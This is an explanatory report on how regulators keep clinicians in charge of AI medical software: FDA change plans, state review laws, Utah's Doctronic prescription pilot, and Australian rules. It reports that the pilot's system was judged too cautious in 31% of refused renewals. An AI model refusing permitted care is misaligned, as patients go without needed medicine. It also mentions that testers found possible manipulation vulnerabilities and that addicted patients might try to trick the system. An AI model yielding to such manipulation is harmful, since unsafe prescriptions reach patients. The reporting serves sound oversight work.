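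Even without a plan, however, the company would make the first judgement about many changes, because it needs a new submission only for those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A plan at least sets the pass mark before the company has a finished product to defend. The law also guards against gradual drift from one product to the next. A later device that relies on similarity to an existing one must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorized, not a version changed under a plan.

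### Software that only gives advice

For some software, a professional's ability to check a recommendation helps decide whether the FDA regulates it at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from the body or from a diagnostic test.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
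- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the professional has no time to examine its reasoning. The new version is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

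A program could qualify for the exemption if it compared a patient's audiogram and speech score with published criteria, recommended an assessment for a cochlear implant, and showed the audiologist the numbers it used. It could not qualify if it reached the same recommendation by analyzing recordings of the patient's brain responses.

The exemption can't cover noise reduction in a hearing aid, which changes the sound without recommending anything to a health professional. It also doesn't cover phone assistants that suggest settings to wearers, because wearers aren't health professionals.

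The exemption assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will check it well enough to make FDA review unnecessary. The experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt this, because doctors followed ChatGPT's wrong advice even though they could read and question its reasoning.

### Decisions that state law reserves for clinicians

State legislatures have been more willing than the FDA to require a person for individual decisions. These four laws are examples:

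| Law | Decision | What the professional must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 1120 (in force since January 2025) | An insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity | A physician or another competent licensed professional makes the decision, considering the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 (July 2026) | An insurer denies care as not medically necessary | A medical director reviews the case individually and uses independent judgement |
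| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (August 2025) | AI produces a recommendation or treatment plan for therapy | A licensed professional reviews and approves it |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 (September 2025) | A practitioner uses AI to help with diagnosis or treatment | The practitioner reviews the records that the AI creates |

California bars insurers from letting software refuse care on medical grounds, but the ban doesn't cover approvals by software.

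Suppose the woman with the 44 dB loss lives in California. Her insurer can refuse to cover hearing aids as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes that decision. The rule doesn't apply if her policy excludes hearing aids for everyone, because that refusal involves no medical judgement. Once she has the aids, no clinician has to approve their adjustments.

It makes sense to require clinician review when an insurer refuses to cover hearing aids, but not each time the aids adjust themselves. A refusal is a single decision that could leave a patient without aids for years, and it saves the insurer money. A reviewer also has time to read her records and call her audiologist. A wrong noise-reduction setting may last only until she leaves a restaurant, she can override it, and the manufacturer gains nothing from it.

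Requiring a clinician to review decisions doesn't guarantee a careful review, however. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna objected that the process didn't deny anyone treatment because it concerned payment for care patients had already received. Arizona requires individual review and independent judgement to prevent approval in bulk, but a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent on each case to enforce this.

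A state that wanted clinicians to approve an insulin pump's doses would probably face another obstacle, because federal law bars states from adding their own requirements to the FDA's specific requirements for a device.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Prescribing is also normally reserved for licensed professionals, but Utah is testing an exception. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other state regulators to suspend enforcement of particular rules for one company and one product. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose generative AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The pilot started in January 2026, according to TechTarget.

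The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription data network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time, and the pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

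Physicians were to check every renewal at first and review less later. Utah later approved similar arrangements for Legion Health, which also handles renewals, and Nolla Health, whose software writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The details about Legion come from a summary by the Utah Office of AI Policy, and those about Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

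| Pilot | Physician checks before issue | Physician checks afterwards | Long-term checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

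Utah has since tightened the first threshold for Doctronic. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and that the office must approve the move to the second phase. Under the old rule, advance review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them wanted blood-pressure tablets. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

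Even 250 prescriptions per group is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. Monthly samples would also be slow to reveal a problem. If the system issued 2,000 renewals a month and one in 500 was dangerous, there would be four dangerous renewals a month. A 5% sample would include an average of 0.2 of them, so even perfect reviewers would typically need about five months to find one.

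### What the first months in Utah showed

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. One of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

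The 97% figure favors the software because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could raise the score but not lower it, since nobody rechecked bad renewals that the first physician had approved too quickly. Legion's agreement requires more than 98% in its first phase. If Utah counts agreement the same way in both pilots, Doctronic's system would have missed that standard on either figure.

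Physicians also disagree with one another, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target. According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. In 31% of the clinical cases where the system did not recommend renewal, physicians thought it had been too cautious. Excess caution is the safer kind of mistake, although a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets can also be harmed.

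Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning would make the system slightly different from the one physicians checked. A change control plan would require the company to specify the adjustment and the test beforehand. The Utah agreement lists benchmarks to report, such as how often the system agrees with physicians, but doesn't set a pass mark for each update.

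About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the safety record can't show how the software would perform alone.

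### The dispute over Utah's later phases

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They feared that the system would authorize renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists other concerns, including that software might miss subtle signs a physician would notice and that people with addictions might try to trick it.

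The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's worry about what happens when advance review ends. The state has since set up a working group with the board, commissioned an independent evaluation of the data and, for the Nolla pilot, had the board choose a physician to oversee the reviews.

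*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) is more favorable. It calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards and notes that it addresses provider shortages and cost.

The paperwork makes responsibility look clearer than it is. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. Patients keep the right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or be able to pay claims itself. But the state also agreed not to enforce certain professional-conduct rules against physicians who rely on the system, provided that they act only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. It is fair to protect physicians from discipline for decisions they never saw, but this also makes the name on a prescription little evidence of who checked it.

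Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the office. Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a third new approval in Utah that month, besides those for Nolla and another renewal service. This approval lets software from Expect Fitness assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first.

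A patient with 90-day renewals needs only about four decisions a year for each drug, so physicians could review these decisions indefinitely, which they could not do for an insulin pump's doses. Utah plans to reduce physician review because one of the pilot's aims is to save physicians time, so the state needs evidence that the software is safe without that review.

### Australia's regulator and the device that keeps changing

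Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) reviewed its rules for medical software in 2024 and considered them largely suitable for AI. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends against separate legal requirements for different types of AI. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, whatever technology it uses.

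The Australian system works best for locked algorithms. The safety assessment happens before a device goes into use, and afterwards the TGA relies on monitoring, reports of harm and recalls. Manufacturers must report significant changes. But a hearing aid that learns its wearer's preferences might reduce high-pitched sound by a fraction of a decibel each week. No single week's change would be significant, yet after a year the wearer might be missing consonants. The TGA acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against devices that change constantly, and that it may be hard to tell when a significant change has happened. Repeating the assessment each time would be slow and expensive.

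Some respondents to the review suggested constant monitoring of such devices in real time. The TGA thinks this would probably be impractical without more AI to do the monitoring. It called for technical guidance on adaptive and generative AI as soon as possible, but did not propose that clinicians check each output. In July 2025 it was still working with other regulators on which changes a predetermined change control plan could include.

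### Privacy policies from December 10, 2026

Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 introduces a different kind of safeguard. From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if all of the following are true:

- The organization has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
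- The program uses personal information about the individual.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

The policy must then describe the kinds of personal information and decisions involved. This applies whether the program uses machine learning or fixed rules, and whether the decision helps or harms the person. Small businesses are often exempt from the Privacy Act, but private health services are not, so an independent audiology clinic would normally have to comply.

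A hearing aid's adjustments probably fall outside the duty. The aid may use personal information, since its settings come from the wearer's audiogram, but reducing the noise in a restaurant for a minute doesn't significantly affect anyone's rights or interests. It is unlike the Act's examples, which are decisions about a legal benefit, rights under a contract, or access to a significant service or support. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the duty more plausibly covers a cloud service that calculates new settings from a wearer's data, or an insulin pump, although it is uncertain whether a court would treat a pump's doses as "decisions" under the Act.

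A clinic is more likely to have to disclose software that ranks wearers for appointments, since the ranking affects access to a health service. But unlike Article 22, the Australian rule gives wearers at the bottom of the list no right to have a person review their case. They could only read in the privacy policy that the clinic makes decisions this way.

### What Hearing Australia means by "AI tools"

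Hearing Australia, a government-owned provider, serves more than 260,000 children and adults a year. It says in its *AI Transparency Statement* (2026), last updated in March, that it does not use AI tools for clinical decision-making. The only clinical tool it describes helps clinicians write notes. Clients must consent to the tool's use, and clinicians review, edit and approve everything it produces. Hearing Australia also uses AI in its business operations but does not name those tools.

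The statement covers the organization's own tools and doesn't mention hearing aids, so a client could read it and then go home with aids that contain a neural network, which they might not expect. This wouldn't contradict the statement, because the clinician chose the aids and the network only processes sound afterwards.

It is unclear from the statement whether Hearing Australia would count a prescription formula as an AI tool if it was developed with machine-learning models. Hearing Australia's research division, the National Acoustic Laboratories, developed NAL-NL3 this way. A clinician who used that formula would still decide on the final settings, but would start from targets that the models had helped to shape.

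Even the note-writing tool can affect care. If a client mentions dizziness but the clinician approves a draft that leaves it out, the next clinician may see no reason to refer the client to a doctor. The TGA's report describes users of AI products who checked the output less rigorously after a brief trial period. It also found that software for drafting clinical notes often suggests diagnoses or treatments that the clinician never mentioned, which could make it a medical device. Hearing Australia says its tool provides no diagnoses. It requires staff to examine AI content critically, but its statement gives no figures for the mistakes they find.
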